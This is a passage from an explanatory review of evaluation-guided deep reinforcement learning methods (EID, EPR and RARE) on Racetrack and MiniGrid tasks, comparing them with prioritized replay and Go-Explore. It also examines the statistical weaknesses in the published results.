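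Meerkamp also tried a more obvious rule, which gave each record the score of the cell the car was in at that moment. The rule often favoured records that were of little use for learning, and Meerkamp dropped it. It probably failed because a cell's score describes a car that starts there from a standstill, while the record may come from a car crossing the cell at full speed. Scoring each record by the cell where its episode started avoids this mismatch. It still helps the agent at later states, because the agent has to improve at those states to drive better from the start.

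The disadvantage is that the whole drive gets the same priority, including the easy final stretch. Most maps also have cells that almost every drive passes through, wherever it starts. On the small Barto map, the algorithm drew records from the busiest cells about 300,000 times each. When Meerkamp started more drives in weak cells, these counts changed by only a few thousand. Both methods control where drives begin, and on some maps this has little influence on where the car spends its time.

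EID and EPR also differ in what they give the network to learn from. EID produces new drives from weak regions, made by the current policy. EPR shows the network the drives it already has more often. In the dead-end example, the buffer holds about 200 drives from the dead end after the warm-up. EPR can raise their share of the replayed records from 2% to 11% at once, if all drives are equally long. With EID, the buffer contains roughly 1,290 such drives after the next 10,000 episodes, 6% of the total. EPR thus acts faster, but on less material, and a network that sees a small set of records again and again can overfit to them. (Drives that end in an early crash leave fewer records, so in practice both shares would be lower.)

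The buffer never discards old drives, because it has room for 100 million records and 110,000 episodes of at most 100 steps produce at most 11 million. Many of these records come from an early, poor policy. Q-learning can still use them, because it estimates the value of the next state from the best action there, whatever the car did at the time. But they may show situations that the current policy no longer gets into.

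EID works with any learning algorithm, as long as the simulator can start training episodes in chosen states. EPR needs a replay buffer, so it cannot be used with algorithms that learn from recent drives and then discard them. But it does not interfere with the training episodes, and only the tests have to start in chosen states.

### Why EPR does not correct for its uneven sampling

DQNPR, from which EPR borrows its machinery, reduces the influence of records that it draws often. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, multiply the update for each record by

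w = (1 / (D · P))^b,

where D is the number of stored records and P the probability of drawing this one, and then divide by the largest such weight. The exponent b rises to 1 by the end of training, at which point the correction is complete. Müller notes that EPR leaves out these weights.

DQNPR needs to correct for uneven sampling because its priorities depend on how an action turned out. Suppose that on the Maze map, where an acceleration fails in 10% of cases, a braking action leads to a situation worth 80 points if it works and 0 if it fails. Its true value is 72. Failures are rare and differ greatly from the prediction, so DQNPR replays them too often. If it draws records in proportion to their error without correction, the estimate settles at 60. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) explains this kind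 of distortion by proving that uneven sampling has the same average effect as even sampling with a different measure of error. In this example, the algorithm in effect minimises the cube of the error instead of its square, which gives outliers too much influence.

EPR does not have this problem. Its priority depends only on where the episode began, which is unrelated to whether a braking action fails. Failures therefore still make up 10% of the replayed attempts at this action, apart from chance variation, and the estimate stays at 72. In *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) separate two effects of prioritized replay. It changes how often the network trains on each state-action pair, and it changes which of that pair's recorded outcomes the network sees. They propose ways to remove the second effect while keeping the first,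 which is the only one EPR has.

A full correction would defeat the purpose of EPR. The algorithm would draw a record from a failing region six times as often as one from a perfect region but give it one sixth of the weight, so on average the network would learn the same thing as with uniform replay. Without the correction, EPR amounts to ordinary DQN with errors on drives from a failing region weighted six times as heavily as those from a perfect region.

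Training more often on some states than others matters because the network is small and uses the same weights for every state, so it cannot get all values exactly right. If the agent kept a separate table entry for every state and action, each entry would eventually settle at the same value however often it was updated. With the network, the priorities influence where the remaining errors fall. EPR reduces errors on drives that start in weak regions, possibly at the expense of the other drives. EID has a similar effect by changing what is in the buffer.

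### The score can differ from the reward

In both methods, E affects only the weights, and the network keeps learning from its usual reward. Gros and colleagues therefore allow any score that simulation can estimate. The 2023 experiments used the average return and the probability of reaching the goal.

Whether the score is the return or the probability of reaching the goal can change which region counts as weak. Suppose a car starting from a distant cell needs 60 steps to reach the goal and succeeds in 99% of its runs. From a nearby cell, it needs 15 steps but crashes in 20% of its runs. With the 2023 rewards, the average return is about 54 points from the distant cell and about 61 from the nearby one. If the return is the score, the distant cell gets slightly more practice, although the car hardly ever fails there. If the goal-reaching probability is the score, the nearby cell gets almost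 twice as much practice as the distant one.

The goal-reaching probability works as a score even though it works badly as a reward. Meerkamp tested it as a reward on the small Barto map with 50% noise, giving 1 point for reaching the goal, nothing otherwise, and no discounting. The agent learned to drive reasonably well, then lost the ability within a few thousand episodes. Meerkamp argues that neighbouring states have almost the same probability of success, so the gap between the best action and the next best is smaller than the network's error. In one test without noise, the car spent 30 steps going back and forth between five cells. A score can be less precise because it only has to distinguish good regions from bad ones.

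Scores also avoid a restriction on rewards. In an MDP, the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so rewarding a car for arriving within 40 steps would require a step counter in the state. A test is applied to the complete run, so it can measure how long the run took. A region's score could likewise be the length of the drive relative to the shortest route, which Meerkamp also measured.

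### How many regions?

Each region's weight depends on the state chosen to represent it, which matters in MiniGrid, where a region holds many states. Suppose that obstacles get in the way in half of the placements belonging to a cell, and that the agent succeeds in 20% of its runs from these and in all of its runs from the others. The average success rate is 0.6, so the region should have a weight of 0.6. If the representative comes from the hard half, the weight is 1.0. If it comes from the easy half, the weight is 0.2, and the region gets a third of the practice it needs. If the method keeps the same representative throughout training, there is a one in two chance that it neglects the region the whole time. Drawing a new representative at each of three stages would reduce that chance to one in eight.

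Smaller regions reduce this error, but the time a stage takes grows in proportion to their number. If runs on the Maze map could also start with the car already moving, each cell would have up to 256 velocities, and testing them all separately would increase Meerkamp's 230 seconds to about 16 hours. Larger regions are faster to test but can hide states where the agent does poorly. Grouping the cells of the Maze map into blocks of four would cut the time to about a minute, but a block might include cells on both sides of a wall, one next to the goal and the other at the far end of a dead end. A compromise would be to test a few states in each large region and split the region only if their results differ.

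Regions of unequal size cause a further problem, because β uses only the start probability of the representative. If all start states are equally likely, a region with a hundred start states gets the same β as a region with one. EID would then change the start distribution even when all evaluation values are equal. This did not affect the experiments, because the regions in Racetrack and MiniGrid are all the same size. For uneven regions, β should be the total start probability of the region's states.

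For tasks that involve movement through space, *DSMC Evaluation Stages* recommends dividing the start states by location. For other tasks, it suggests dividing the range of a state variable into intervals. Meerkamp doubted that every task has a set of test states that is both meaningful and small enough, and considered this the main limitation of the approach, because without such a set there are no scores to feed back into training.

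## What did the first experiments on grid worlds find?

In the Saarbrücken group's first experiments, EID and EPR helped on maps where a few places are much harder than the rest, but made little difference on a map without such places. On the maps where they helped, results usually improved much more in the hard places than on average over the whole map.

### Maps, learners and reporting

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* compares the algorithms on three Racetrack maps and one MiniGrid room. Barto-big is a standard map from the 1990s. The group designed the other two, River and Maze, to expose weak spots. River has several goal lines and a blind alley. Maze has long, narrow corridors and several dead ends, which the car can leave only by driving away from the goal. An acceleration fails half the time on Barto-big and River but only one time in ten on Maze, because its corridors are already difficult.

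Meerkamp first tried the method on Barto-small, another standard map, with 50% noise. Plain DQN reached the goal in 92.7% of its runs and EID in 92.8%, while the best possible policy reaches it in 95.4%. DQN was already close to the limit, and most start cells on that map are about equally hard, so extra starts in the weaker cells changed little. Meerkamp therefore built maps with more uneven difficulty, including River and Maze. This is a sensible way to test a method that targets weak spots, but the results don't show how many tasks have weak spots of this kind.

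Both benchmarks also use small networks. The Racetrack network has 5,769 adjustable weights, and the MiniGrid network is larger only because its two layers have 128 neurons each instead of 64 and its input includes the content of every cell. The experiments kept the network sizes fixed, so they do not show whether a larger network would have fewer weak spots without any steering.

The group used three value-based learners: DQN, DQNPR and dueling DQN. Dueling DQN splits the network's output into the value of a state, V(s), and the advantage of each action in that state, A(s, a), and adds the two:

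Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

The network can then learn that a state is bad without working out exactly how the actions compare there. The group added EID and EPR to DQN and to dueling DQN, once with the average return as the score and once with the goal-reaching probability. (It also tried an actor-critic learner, which did far worse than the value-based ones with or without evaluation stages.)

All algorithms trained for the same number of episodes, not counting test runs. They used matching random seeds, so their first 10,000 episodes were identical, and any difference between DQN and EID must come from what happened after the first evaluation stage. The reward was tuned for plain DQN, which if anything favours the baseline.

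The reporting is a weaker point. Results in deep reinforcement learning depend heavily on the random seed, so the group trained each agent several times. It reported the average over these training runs in 2021 but the best run in 2023, which favours algorithms whose results vary more. Suppose two algorithms both average 85%, with standard deviations of 2 and 6 points. The best of five runs will then be around 87% for the first and 92% for the second. If plain DQN is the more variable of the two, which seems plausible, the 2023 results understate the benefit of evaluation stages. Reporting only the best run also leaves out the spread, so readers can't judge whether a small difference would hold up with other seeds. For RARE, Gros and colleagues instead averaged over all agents that had learned to reach the goal.

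### With return as the score

When the score is the average return, the tests measure the same quantity that training maximises, and only the places where the agent practises change. The group wanted to know whether this makes the agent perform more evenly across the map.

On Maze, plain DQN and DQNPR earned low returns in the dead ends and in the two right-hand corners, which are far from the goal at the top left. EID and EPR did much better in these places. They also reduced the variance of the return across the map by up to about 40% compared with DQN and DQNPR, most clearly on Maze. This variance is the average squared difference between a cell's return and the map's mean. The average return rose slightly.

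A 40% lower variance is a smaller change than it sounds, because the standard deviation falls by only 23%. It also goes together naturally with a small rise in the average. Suppose nine tenths of a map's cells have a return of 75 points and the rest are dead ends with a return of 10. Raising the dead ends to 25 points cuts the variance by 41% but lifts the average only from 68.5 to 70. (The variance can also fall because the good cells get worse, so it means little without the average.)

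In the 2021 results, variance fell by up to about 50%. The reduction was large on River and Maze, but on Barto-big, EID and EPR had about the same variance as DQN. The reduction was smaller in the later publication. It is hard to say why, because between the two publications the group switched from average to best results and added the priority floor to EID.

Even with evaluation stages, returns in the hard parts of Maze stayed lower than elsewhere. The group explained this by the noise, which they said makes it impossible to cross the map without a high risk of crashing. Meerkamp's calculations with a model checker, for Maze at the same noise level, contradict this. The best possible policy reaches the goal with a probability of 97% on average over the start cells and 96% over the hard ones. Distance probably accounts for part of the low returns, since discounting reduces the goal reward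 to 55 points after a drive of 60 steps. The rest must come from the agent driving worse than it could. In 2021 the group gave the same explanation for River, where it fits better, because even the best policy there fails in about 11% of runs from the hard cells.

The group also counted how often each algorithm trained on each cell of River. DQN spread its training fairly evenly, except that it saw the blind alley more often because the car needs extra steps to turn around there. EID and EPR focused on the difficult parts. This supports the claim that the improvement came from extra practice on those parts, since the algorithms were otherwise the same.

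The group tested dueling DQN only on Maze, because DQN had left little room for improvement on the other two maps. The average return over the whole map was about the same with and without evaluation stages. But EID and EPR earned clearly higher returns in the regions that the group had selected as especially difficult. Either these regions are too small to change the average much, or other cells lost a little.

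The selected regions are the dead ends on River and Maze, and the narrow passages and the cells furthest from the goal in MiniGrid. The group picked them by hand, based on the layout of the map. If it had picked the cells where its DQN agent did worst, even a second DQN agent with a different seed would probably have done better there, because some of an agent's weak spots are due to chance. Selecting by layout largely avoids this bias, but it limits the comparison to weak spots that a person would expect. Comparing the weakest tenth of each agent's cells, wherever they lie, would have included the unexpected ones.

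In MiniGrid, DQN again did quite well. EID and EPR improved mainly at the top of the grid, where the agent is furthest from the goal and must still pass most of the obstacles. They earned a higher average return than DQN and DQNPR over the whole grid, and especially in the selected regions. With dueling DQN, the results are less clear. The heat maps look much alike, and EPR's seems slightly worse than the baseline's. The average return over the whole grid was still slightly higher for both methods, and EPR had the larger gain in the selected regions.

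### With goal-reaching probability as the score

The group then repeated the experiments with the probability of reaching the goal as the score and compared the trained agents by how often they reached it.

| Task | Learner | Whole map | Selected regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-big | DQN | no gain | none selected |
| River | DQN | higher | higher, mostly by more |
| Maze | DQN | higher | higher, mostly by more |
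| Maze | Dueling DQN | about equal | clearly higher |
| MiniGrid | DQN | higher | higher, by more |
| MiniGrid | Dueling DQN | EID slightly lower, EPR higher | higher, especially with EPR |

The group attributes the lack of improvement on Barto-big to the map's simpler structure. EID did slightly worse than its baseline in one case, dueling DQN in MiniGrid. The agent still improved in the selected regions there, so it must have performed worse elsewhere on the grid.

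The group compared agents scored by goal-reaching probability only with DQN, DQNPR and dueling DQN, not with agents scored by return. The return-scored agents also practised more in the dead ends, and they may have reached the goal just as often. The experiments therefore support using evaluation stages, but they do not show whether it matters that the tests measure the goal directly, which was one of the group's two reasons for testing during training.

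### Exact figures from the forerunner

Meerkamp's master's thesis, which introduced the method, gives exact figures for five maps. It compares plain DQN with EID (still without a priority floor) and with a combination of EID and EPR. Each method continued training from the same initial agent ten times, with different seeds. From each training, Meerkamp kept the tested version with the highest average goal-reaching probability. This selection also applied to DQN, which made no other use of the tests. A final test then evaluated each method's ten selected versions with 26,492 runs per cell.

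The table lists average goal-reaching probabilities in per cent. The hard cells are regions that Meerkamp marked on each map, including the official starting line on every map except Narrow Alley.

| Map | Cells | Best possible | DQN | EID | EID and EPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barto-big | all | 98.9 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| | hard | 97.1 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Ring | all | 98.2 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 93.3 |
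| | hard | 96.5 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Narrow Alley | all | 99.4 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| | hard | 79.8 | 32.9 | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| River | all | 96.7 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 84.4 |
| | hard | 89.2 | 46.1 | 58.1 | 60.4 |
| Maze | all | 97.4 | 87.1 | 93.0 | 92.1 |
| | hard | 96.0 | 59.8 | 86.5 | 84.8 |

On Maze, the car failed to reach the goal in 40% of its runs from the hard cells with DQN and in under 14% with EID, which closed about three quarters of the gap between DQN and the best possible policy. On River, EID closed only a little over a quarter of the gap. The differences in the hard cells of Barto-big and Ring are 0.5 to 1.5 points and could easily be chance, particularly since all ten trainings started from the same initial agent and so varied less than ten independent trainings would. Meerkamp also found that the car drove slightly worse with EID in the easy cells near the goal on Barto-big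 and River.

Narrow Alley has the largest gain of all, and the map is simple enough to see why. A long, easy road leads to the goal, and there is also a zigzag shortcut in which only one or two of the nine actions are safe at any point. Getting out from the middle of the shortcut takes six moves, and after each of the first five the car has to brake to a standstill before it can change direction. The noise on this map is 10%, and a failed braking action means a crash, so even a perfect driver gets out with a probability of only

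0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

The right actions are not hard to learn, because the wrong ones lead to a crash almost immediately. But the shortcut has few cells, and many drives that start there end after a single step, so the replay buffer contains very few records from it. DQN kept forgetting what it had learned about the shortcut, whereas EID, by starting there more often, found a way out in most training runs. Evaluation stages should be best at fixing this kind of weakness, where the agent needs a skill in one small region that it uses nowhere else and ordinary training supplies too few examples.

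Combining EPR with EID gave no consistent advantage. The combination did better than EID alone in the hard cells of three maps and worse on Ring and Maze. Meerkamp suspects that on Maze it concentrated too much on the hard cells. A car that starts in a far corner must drive through the rest of the map to reach the goal, so too little training there also hurts its results from the corner. In the group's later experiments, neither EPR nor EID was consistently better. EPR did slightly better in 2021 when the score was the return, and it did better in 2023 with dueling DQN in MiniGrid.

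### Two pairs of agents on Maze

Müller's thesis illustrates EID and EPR with two pairs of agents, again on Maze with starts from every free cell. The first comparison used the goal-reaching probability as the score. The EID agent reached the goal in 72% of its runs on average, and the DQN agent in 62%. DQN was weakest on the far right of the map, where EID trained more often and did much better.

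The size of the gain means little by itself, because it comes from one pair of agents and the baseline varies so much between studies. DQN averaged 87% on Maze in Meerkamp's experiments, compared with 62% for DQN and 72% for EID in Müller's. The two theses used different crash penalties and may have differed in other ways. Training details seem to affect the score on this map by more than the ten points between EID and DQN.

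In the other pair, EPR used the return as its score and earned an average return of 47 points, while DQNPR earned 0. With Müller's rewards, a car that arrives in 30 steps a fifth of the time and otherwise crashes would average close to 0. DQNPR did well only in the upper left of the map, near the goal, where it also concentrated its training. EPR spread its training more evenly across the map.

DQNPR is a weak baseline, so this result for EPR is less impressive than it looks. The group itself called DQNPR's performance lacklustre in 2021, and the 2023 experiments ran it with full prioritization (α = 1), so a milder setting might have done better. Plain DQN, which samples its records uniformly, would have been a more informative comparison, because EPR's advantage here was that it trained more evenly.

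## What if every run of the task starts in the same place?

In all the experiments so far, a run could begin on any free cell. Most tasks have far fewer start states. A delivery robot always sets off from its depot, and under the usual rules of Racetrack the car starts on a short line. EID and EPR can only shift practice from one official start state to another, so they have very little effect on such tasks. Suppose the line has two cells, from which the car reaches the goal with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.78. EID would begin 47.5% of the episodes on the first cell and 52.5% on the second, which is hardly a change from plain DQN. EPR does no better, because every record in the replay buffer comes from a run that began on one of these two cells, so all records have nearly the same priority.

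Müller demonstrates the problem on River-deadend, a map with five goal lines and a dead end. An EID agent that always began on the starting line reached a goal in only 80% of its runs. A heat map of its probability of reaching a goal from each cell showed that it drove well only from the left side of the map. A second heat map, of the states it had trained on, showed that it had also trained mostly on that side. Müller concludes that the car probably fails when it gets into other parts of the map.

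The car never starts in those parts, but failed accelerations can carry it there. Running more episodes from the starting line adds practice there only slowly. If the car strays into some corner in one episode out of fifty, 10,000 episodes give about 200 visits, many of which end in a crash a few steps later. To practice the corner more often, the agent needs episodes that begin there.

### Making start states out of visited states

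To solve this, Müller collects states that the car visits during training and uses some of them as additional start states, called pseudo initial states. The evaluation stages test them just like the official ones. Every 10,000 episodes, the algorithm selects a new set from the states visited since the last selection. The set can contain up to a quarter as many states as the map has free cells. If the algorithm finds too few, it fills the rest of the set with the best ones from earlier rounds.

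The thesis compares four ways of choosing these states:

- The random strategy keeps each visited state with a chance of one half and later draws from this pool at random. Places where the car often drives therefore supply most of the start states.
- The crash strategy goes back five steps from every crash and keeps the state the car was in then. It sorts these states by map cell and picks one from each of the cells with the most entries.
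- The value strategy looks for steps in which the network's estimate of the expected return drops sharply, and keeps the state just before the drop. The idea is that the car left a good path there.
- The novelty strategy prefers unfamiliar states. It uses two extra networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction is good for states the car has often visited and poor for states it has rarely seen, so the size of the error is a measure of novelty.

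The crash strategy depends on five steps being the right distance. If the car is already too fast to stop five steps before the crash, it will crash again after a restart there, and the same state can be chosen again as a start state in the next round. Something like this may have happened on Maze, where one agent with the crash strategy took its start states from only a few areas and never reached the goal line. Müller suspects that it could not learn to avoid the crashes from those states.

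The value strategy has a different weakness, which is that it can pick states where bad luck loses many points but practice doesn't help. In the earlier braking example, the action is worth 80 points when it works, 0 when it fails and 72 on average. Even a perfectly accurate estimate drops by 72 points when the brakes fail, so the strategy picks this state although the car did nothing wrong. The tests afterwards partly make up for this, since EID gives few episodes to a state from which the car usually succeeds.

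All four strategies need a rule that keeps the chosen states apart, because the states with the highest scores tend to lie next to each other. Müller tried four rules. Three allow at most one state per cell, per block of 2 × 2 cells, or per block of 3 × 3 cells. The fourth always adds the state furthest from all those already chosen, and its distance measure also counts differences in velocity. A strict rule covers more of the map but may reject some of the most useful states.

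### The archive in RARE

Gros and colleagues developed the idea further in 2024 as RARE ("regret and state restoration in evaluation-based deep reinforcement learning"), which keeps an archive of states the agent has visited. Before every evaluation stage, RARE merges the old archive with the newly visited states and trims the result to a fixed size, whereas the thesis version starts each selection from newly visited states. A state from early in training can therefore stay in RARE's archive as long as it remains useful.

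Gros and colleagues use two measures of how relevant a state is. One is the novelty measure described above. The other is the size of the value error,

|V(s) − (V(s′) + r)|,

where s′ is the next state and r the reward on the way. This differs from the value strategy in that a surprising rise counts as much as a drop. It shares the weakness with chance events: in the braking example, the error is 72 points when the brakes fail and 8 when they work, even though the network's estimate is correct.

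There are also two ways to trim the archive. The first groups similar states into clusters and keeps the most relevant state from each. The second starts with the most relevant state overall and repeatedly adds the state furthest from those already kept. Trimming matters because on Maze the archive has room for only about one state in a thousand.

The original RARE code groups archived states by their position on the map, according to *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Scherer, 2025), a later bachelor's thesis from Saarbrücken. The RARE paper omits this detail. A stationary car and a car crossing the same cell at full speed therefore share an entry, although the second may be one step from a crash.

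After the trimming, DSMC tests every archived state and every official start state. RARE then weights each state by its evaluation regret, the gap between the best score thought attainable there and the current one, rather than by the score alone. Its EID and EPR variants use these weights the same way the original methods use theirs.

### How Go-Explore differs

*Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) had already described starting new episodes from a memory of recent states, chosen either uniformly or with priorities like those of DQNPR. These priorities, like EPR's, need no correction, because failed accelerations still occur as often as they should. The method puts a time limit on runs from restored states, whereas the Saarbrücken agents drive until they arrive, crash or reach the usual step limit.

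The method most similar to RARE is Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) presented in *First return, then explore* for video games in which rewards are hard to find. They argue that ordinary agents explore badly because they may forget how to return to a promising area, and because their random actions throughout the run may stop them from reaching it even if they know the way. Go-Explore avoids both problems by storing the states it finds in an archive, with one entry for each group of similar states. It picks an entry, restores it in the simulator, explores from there with random actions, and adds any new states to the archive. In a second phase, it trains a network on the best runs, adding random disturbances so that the network learns to cope with them.

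On Montezuma's Revenge, a very difficult game for earlier algorithms, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, compared with a previous best of 11,618. When a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf, an ordinary learning algorithm received no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore produced a reliable agent in 99% of its attempts.

Go-Explore and RARE differ mainly in which archived states they restore. In its main version, Go-Explore gives each entry the weight

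W = 1 / √(C + 1),

where C is the number of exploration rounds in which the agent has visited it. An entry with 99 visits is thus a tenth as likely as one with none. How safely the agent acts there plays no part. Now take a narrow passage that the car drives through in almost every run and in which it crashes 20% of the time. Go-Explore would hardly ever restart there, because the passage is so familiar, while an evaluation stage would pick it out as a weak spot. For an empty corner that the car rarely visits but handles easily, the reverse is true. The two methods agree where the agent is weak because it has hardly been there, and Müller expects this to be common.

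### What the simulator must be able to do

State restoration is trivial in Racetrack, where the program only has to overwrite four numbers. MiniGrid with the door takes a little more, because the program has to restore the agent's position and direction, whether the door is open, and the position of every obstacle. Physics simulations are harder. Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, had no function for returning to an earlier state, so Scherer had to change the simulator's source code to use RARE with it. To restore a state, the program now sets the simulation time, the positions and velocities of all joints, the activation of the motors and the last control signals. It also puts every object back in its old place, reuses the random seed of the original episode, and skips a step that would otherwise move the goal.

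When the simulator restores the state during an evaluation stage, it must not repeat the random events that followed it before. Otherwise all 738 runs could have the same outcome, and the estimate would be 0 or 1 whatever the true probability.

Outside a simulator, even an ordinary restart takes work, because a person or a pre-programmed routine has to bring a robot back to its starting position after each attempt, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out. The paper proposes training a second policy to do this. Gros and colleagues suggest a similar policy that would steer the agent from an official start to the archived state it should practise from, but they did not use it in their experiments. Ecoffet and colleagues built a version of Go-Explore with such a policy, and it also beat earlier algorithms. Their policy aims only for the right group of states, because reaching one exact state is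 very hard.

That is good enough for exploration but less so for an evaluation stage, because the estimate would describe a mixture of similar states instead of a single one. The agent would also have to return to the starting point for each of the 738 test runs. With a real car, this would mean driving repeatedly to a point a few steps short of a crash, so for now RARE is a method for training in simulation.

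### Keeping the starting line in practice

In early experiments, Müller found that agents which practised too much in pseudo initial states could forget how to drive from the starting line, and so could no longer solve the original task. The remedy is a balancing weight, ψ, which follows the average evaluation value Ē of the official start states:

ψ = Ē, but at least 0.2 and at most 0.8.

The share of practice that begins away from the line is meant to grow with ψ. If the car reaches the goal from the line in half of its runs, ψ is 0.5. If its success rate falls to 30%, ψ falls as well, and the line gets more practice until the car recovers. The upper limit keeps some practice on the line even when the car drives perfectly from there, because otherwise it would soon start to forget how. The lower limit is for agents that have never reached the goal. Their average is 0, so without the limit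 they would always start on the line, where they are stuck.

To keep ψ up to date, Müller tested the official start states every 100 episodes and the pseudo initial states only every 10,000. A starting line has few cells, but each test takes 738 runs, so testing just two cells would need 1,476 runs every 100 episodes. That is about 15 per training episode, compared with 11 for the pseudo initial states on Maze. RARE tests both kinds of states every 10,000 episodes, which takes fewer runs, but an agent can forget a lot before ψ is updated.

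The EID variant of RARE may have another problem. Gros and colleagues' formula multiplies the weight of each archived state by ψ and the weight of each official start state by 1 − ψ, without first balancing the two groups. With two start cells, 151 archived states and equal regret everywhere, only 5% of episodes would begin on the start line at ψ = 0.2, and about 0.3% at ψ = 0.8. If the code follows the formula, ψ offers much less protection than its limits suggest. The EPR variant avoids this because it begins half of all episodes in official start states and half in archived ones, and uses ψ only to set the replay priorities. The EID variant's good results suggest either that the code does balance the groups or that practice from nearby archived states is nearly as useful as practice from the start line.

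### Results from the starting line

Müller tested the method on River-deadend, Maze and Hansen-bigger, a map with the longest way from start to goal and frequent changes between straights and bends. Accelerations failed in half of all cases on River-deadend and in a quarter on the other two. All runs began on the starting line, and training lasted 100,000 episodes. There were 32 versions of the method, one for each combination of EID or EPR, four selection strategies and four spacing rules, and two baselines, DQN for EID and DQNPR for EPR. With five seeds on each of the three maps, this makes 510 agents, which took about 224 hours to train on a laptop processor. (With PPO, another learning algorithm, the method did far worse.)

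With the goal-reaching probability as the score, EID beat DQN in nine of twelve comparisons, and EPR beat DQNPR in ten of twelve. Each comparison is between one selection strategy and the baseline on one map:

| Map | EID strategies better than DQN | EPR strategies better than DQNPR |
|---|---|---|
| River-deadend | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Maze | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Hansen-bigger | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

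These counts are much weaker evidence than they look. Each entry compares the best agent that used a strategy with the best baseline agent. The appendix shows that the winning agents used different spacing rules, so the best one came from 20 trained agents, four rules with five seeds each. The baseline has no spacing rule, so its best agent came from only five. If the method had no effect at all, the best of all 25 agents would still be among the 20 in four cases out of five. Luck alone would thus win 9.6 of 12 comparisons on average, which is almost exactly what EID and EPR achieved. (The four comparisons on each map also share a baseline, so they are not independent.)

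How much a larger pool helps depends on how widely results vary between seeds. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 agents is on average 0.7 standard deviations better than the best of five. On Maze, the best EID agents were only 3% ahead of DQN, and a standard deviation of four or five points would be enough to explain that. EPR was ahead of DQNPR by up to 15%, but that figure is for the best of the four strategies, and so for the best of 80 agents, which by chance alone would average about 1.3 standard deviations better than the best of five. The standard deviation would have to be about 12 points for chance to produce such a gap. That is possible on a difficult map, but a real improvement seems more likely.

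Ecoffet and colleagues dealt with selection more carefully. They picked the best version of each agent in a first test, tested it again on 1,000 new episodes, and averaged the results over five or ten training runs. For the thesis, the averaging would matter more than the second test, because a second test removes only the luck of the first one. An agent that was lucky in training really is the better driver and will do well again.

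The choice of spacing rule shows the same pattern. Müller observes that most of the best agents used a stricter rule than one state per cell. In the experiments above, this was true of 18 out of 24, which is the number expected by chance, since three of the four rules are stricter. In a second series, which used the return as the score, it was true of 22 out of 24, which suggests that spreading the states out helps.

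On River-deadend, the baselines already reached a goal from the line in nearly all runs, so there was little left to gain. Most routes there only require driving straight, so the car rarely enters the difficult parts of the map. The 80% agent from the beginning of this section was therefore not typical of training on this map. The agents with the random strategy scored 100%, which Müller calls perfectly safe driving, although 738 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 0.4%.

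No selection effect can explain the results on Hansen-bigger, though. No DQN or DQNPR agent learned to drive from the start to the goal, and the best ones averaged success rates of only 7% and 1%, respectively, over all cells of the map. With each of the four strategies, the best agent had a high success rate from the starting line. The way to the goal is long, and a car that always starts at the beginning and crashes halfway never receives a reward. Restarts let it continue from the furthest point it has reached until it eventually finds the goal, and what it learns there can spread back towards the start.

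Go-Explore offers the same benefit without statistical testing. Even the random strategy was enough on Hansen-bigger. The thesis doesn't compare the evaluation stages with DQN agents that restart from visited states chosen uniformly at random, as in *Exploring Restart Distributions*, so it doesn't show what those stages contribute.

The results are more mixed when the score is the return. These tests take many more runs, so Müller used only three seeds. On River-deadend, EID earned a higher return than DQN with every strategy, and with less variance, but EPR did not beat DQNPR. On Maze, one EID strategy matched DQN's return and none exceeded it, and novelty was the only EPR strategy that was clearly better than DQNPR. Yet all the EPR agents drove much better than DQNPR from the rest of the Maze map. Practice away from the route made the car better there but not necessarily from the starting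 line, which is all that the original task requires.

### Results for RARE

In the example that opens the RARE paper, the car starts on one of two cells in the lower right corner of a map and must reach the top. DQN reached the goal with a probability of 0.50, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. DQN had practised almost only near the start, and Go-Explore had practised across the map, but less systematically than RARE. The RARE agent still fails in about a quarter of its runs, so it is "safe" only relative to the other two.

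On the three Racetrack maps, Gros and colleagues found the same pattern as the thesis. Both variants of RARE, EID and EPR, were about level with the baselines on River-deadend and better on Maze and Hansen-bigger, in return and goal-reaching probability. In MiniGrid with the door, DQN and DQNPR never found the goal. Go-Explore did, but both RARE variants scored clearly higher, although their archive could hold only 17 states.

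Go-Explore makes this a better test than the one in the thesis because it also restarts from stored states. Besides choosing states differently, Go-Explore explores with random actions and trains its network afterwards from recorded runs, while RARE's network learns throughout. Some of RARE's lead may come from these differences in exploration and training rather than from the evaluation stages.

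The RARE paper's averages also leave out the agents that never reached the goal. Suppose one algorithm produces five agents with a success rate of 0.80, and another produces two with 0.90 and three that never reach the goal. The published averages would be 0.80 and 0.90, although the second algorithm's true average is 0.36. We can't correct the averages because the paper doesn't give the number of failures. The omission probably favours the baselines, which were more likely to get stuck. If so, RARE's real lead is larger than the published one. The omission matters less to someone who wants a single good agent, because an agent that never reaches the goal is easy to recognise and replace by training another. But the averages don't show how many attempts that would take.

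## Should training go to the weakest states or to those that can still improve?

EID and EPR give the most practice to the states with the lowest scores. This is wasteful where the score is low because no policy could do better. For example, a car moving four cells per step down a straight corridor, with five free cells left before a wall, always crashes because it needs at least six to stop. This state's evaluation value is 0 at every stage, so a score based on failure gives it top priority until training ends.

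When every run begins at a standstill, few start states are hopeless. The archive of visited states is riskier, because it can contain a car that is one step away from a crash. Suppose a crash is unavoidable from 30 of the 151 archived states on Maze, and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs from the others. With the priority floor of 0.2, the hopeless states have a total weight of 30 × 1.2 = 36, and the others have 121 × 0.3 ≈ 36. About half of the practice from archived states would then start in hopeless ones. A few such episodes are useful, since the network must learn that these states are worthless before it can learn to avoid them. After that, the agent needs practice from a few steps earlier, when the car can still brake.

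States where even a perfect agent sometimes fails cause a milder form of the problem. In the middle of the shortcut on Narrow Alley, for example, a perfect driver gets out only 59% of the time. EID would keep giving this cell about three times as many starts as a cell where the agent always succeeds.

### Weakness, regret and learnability

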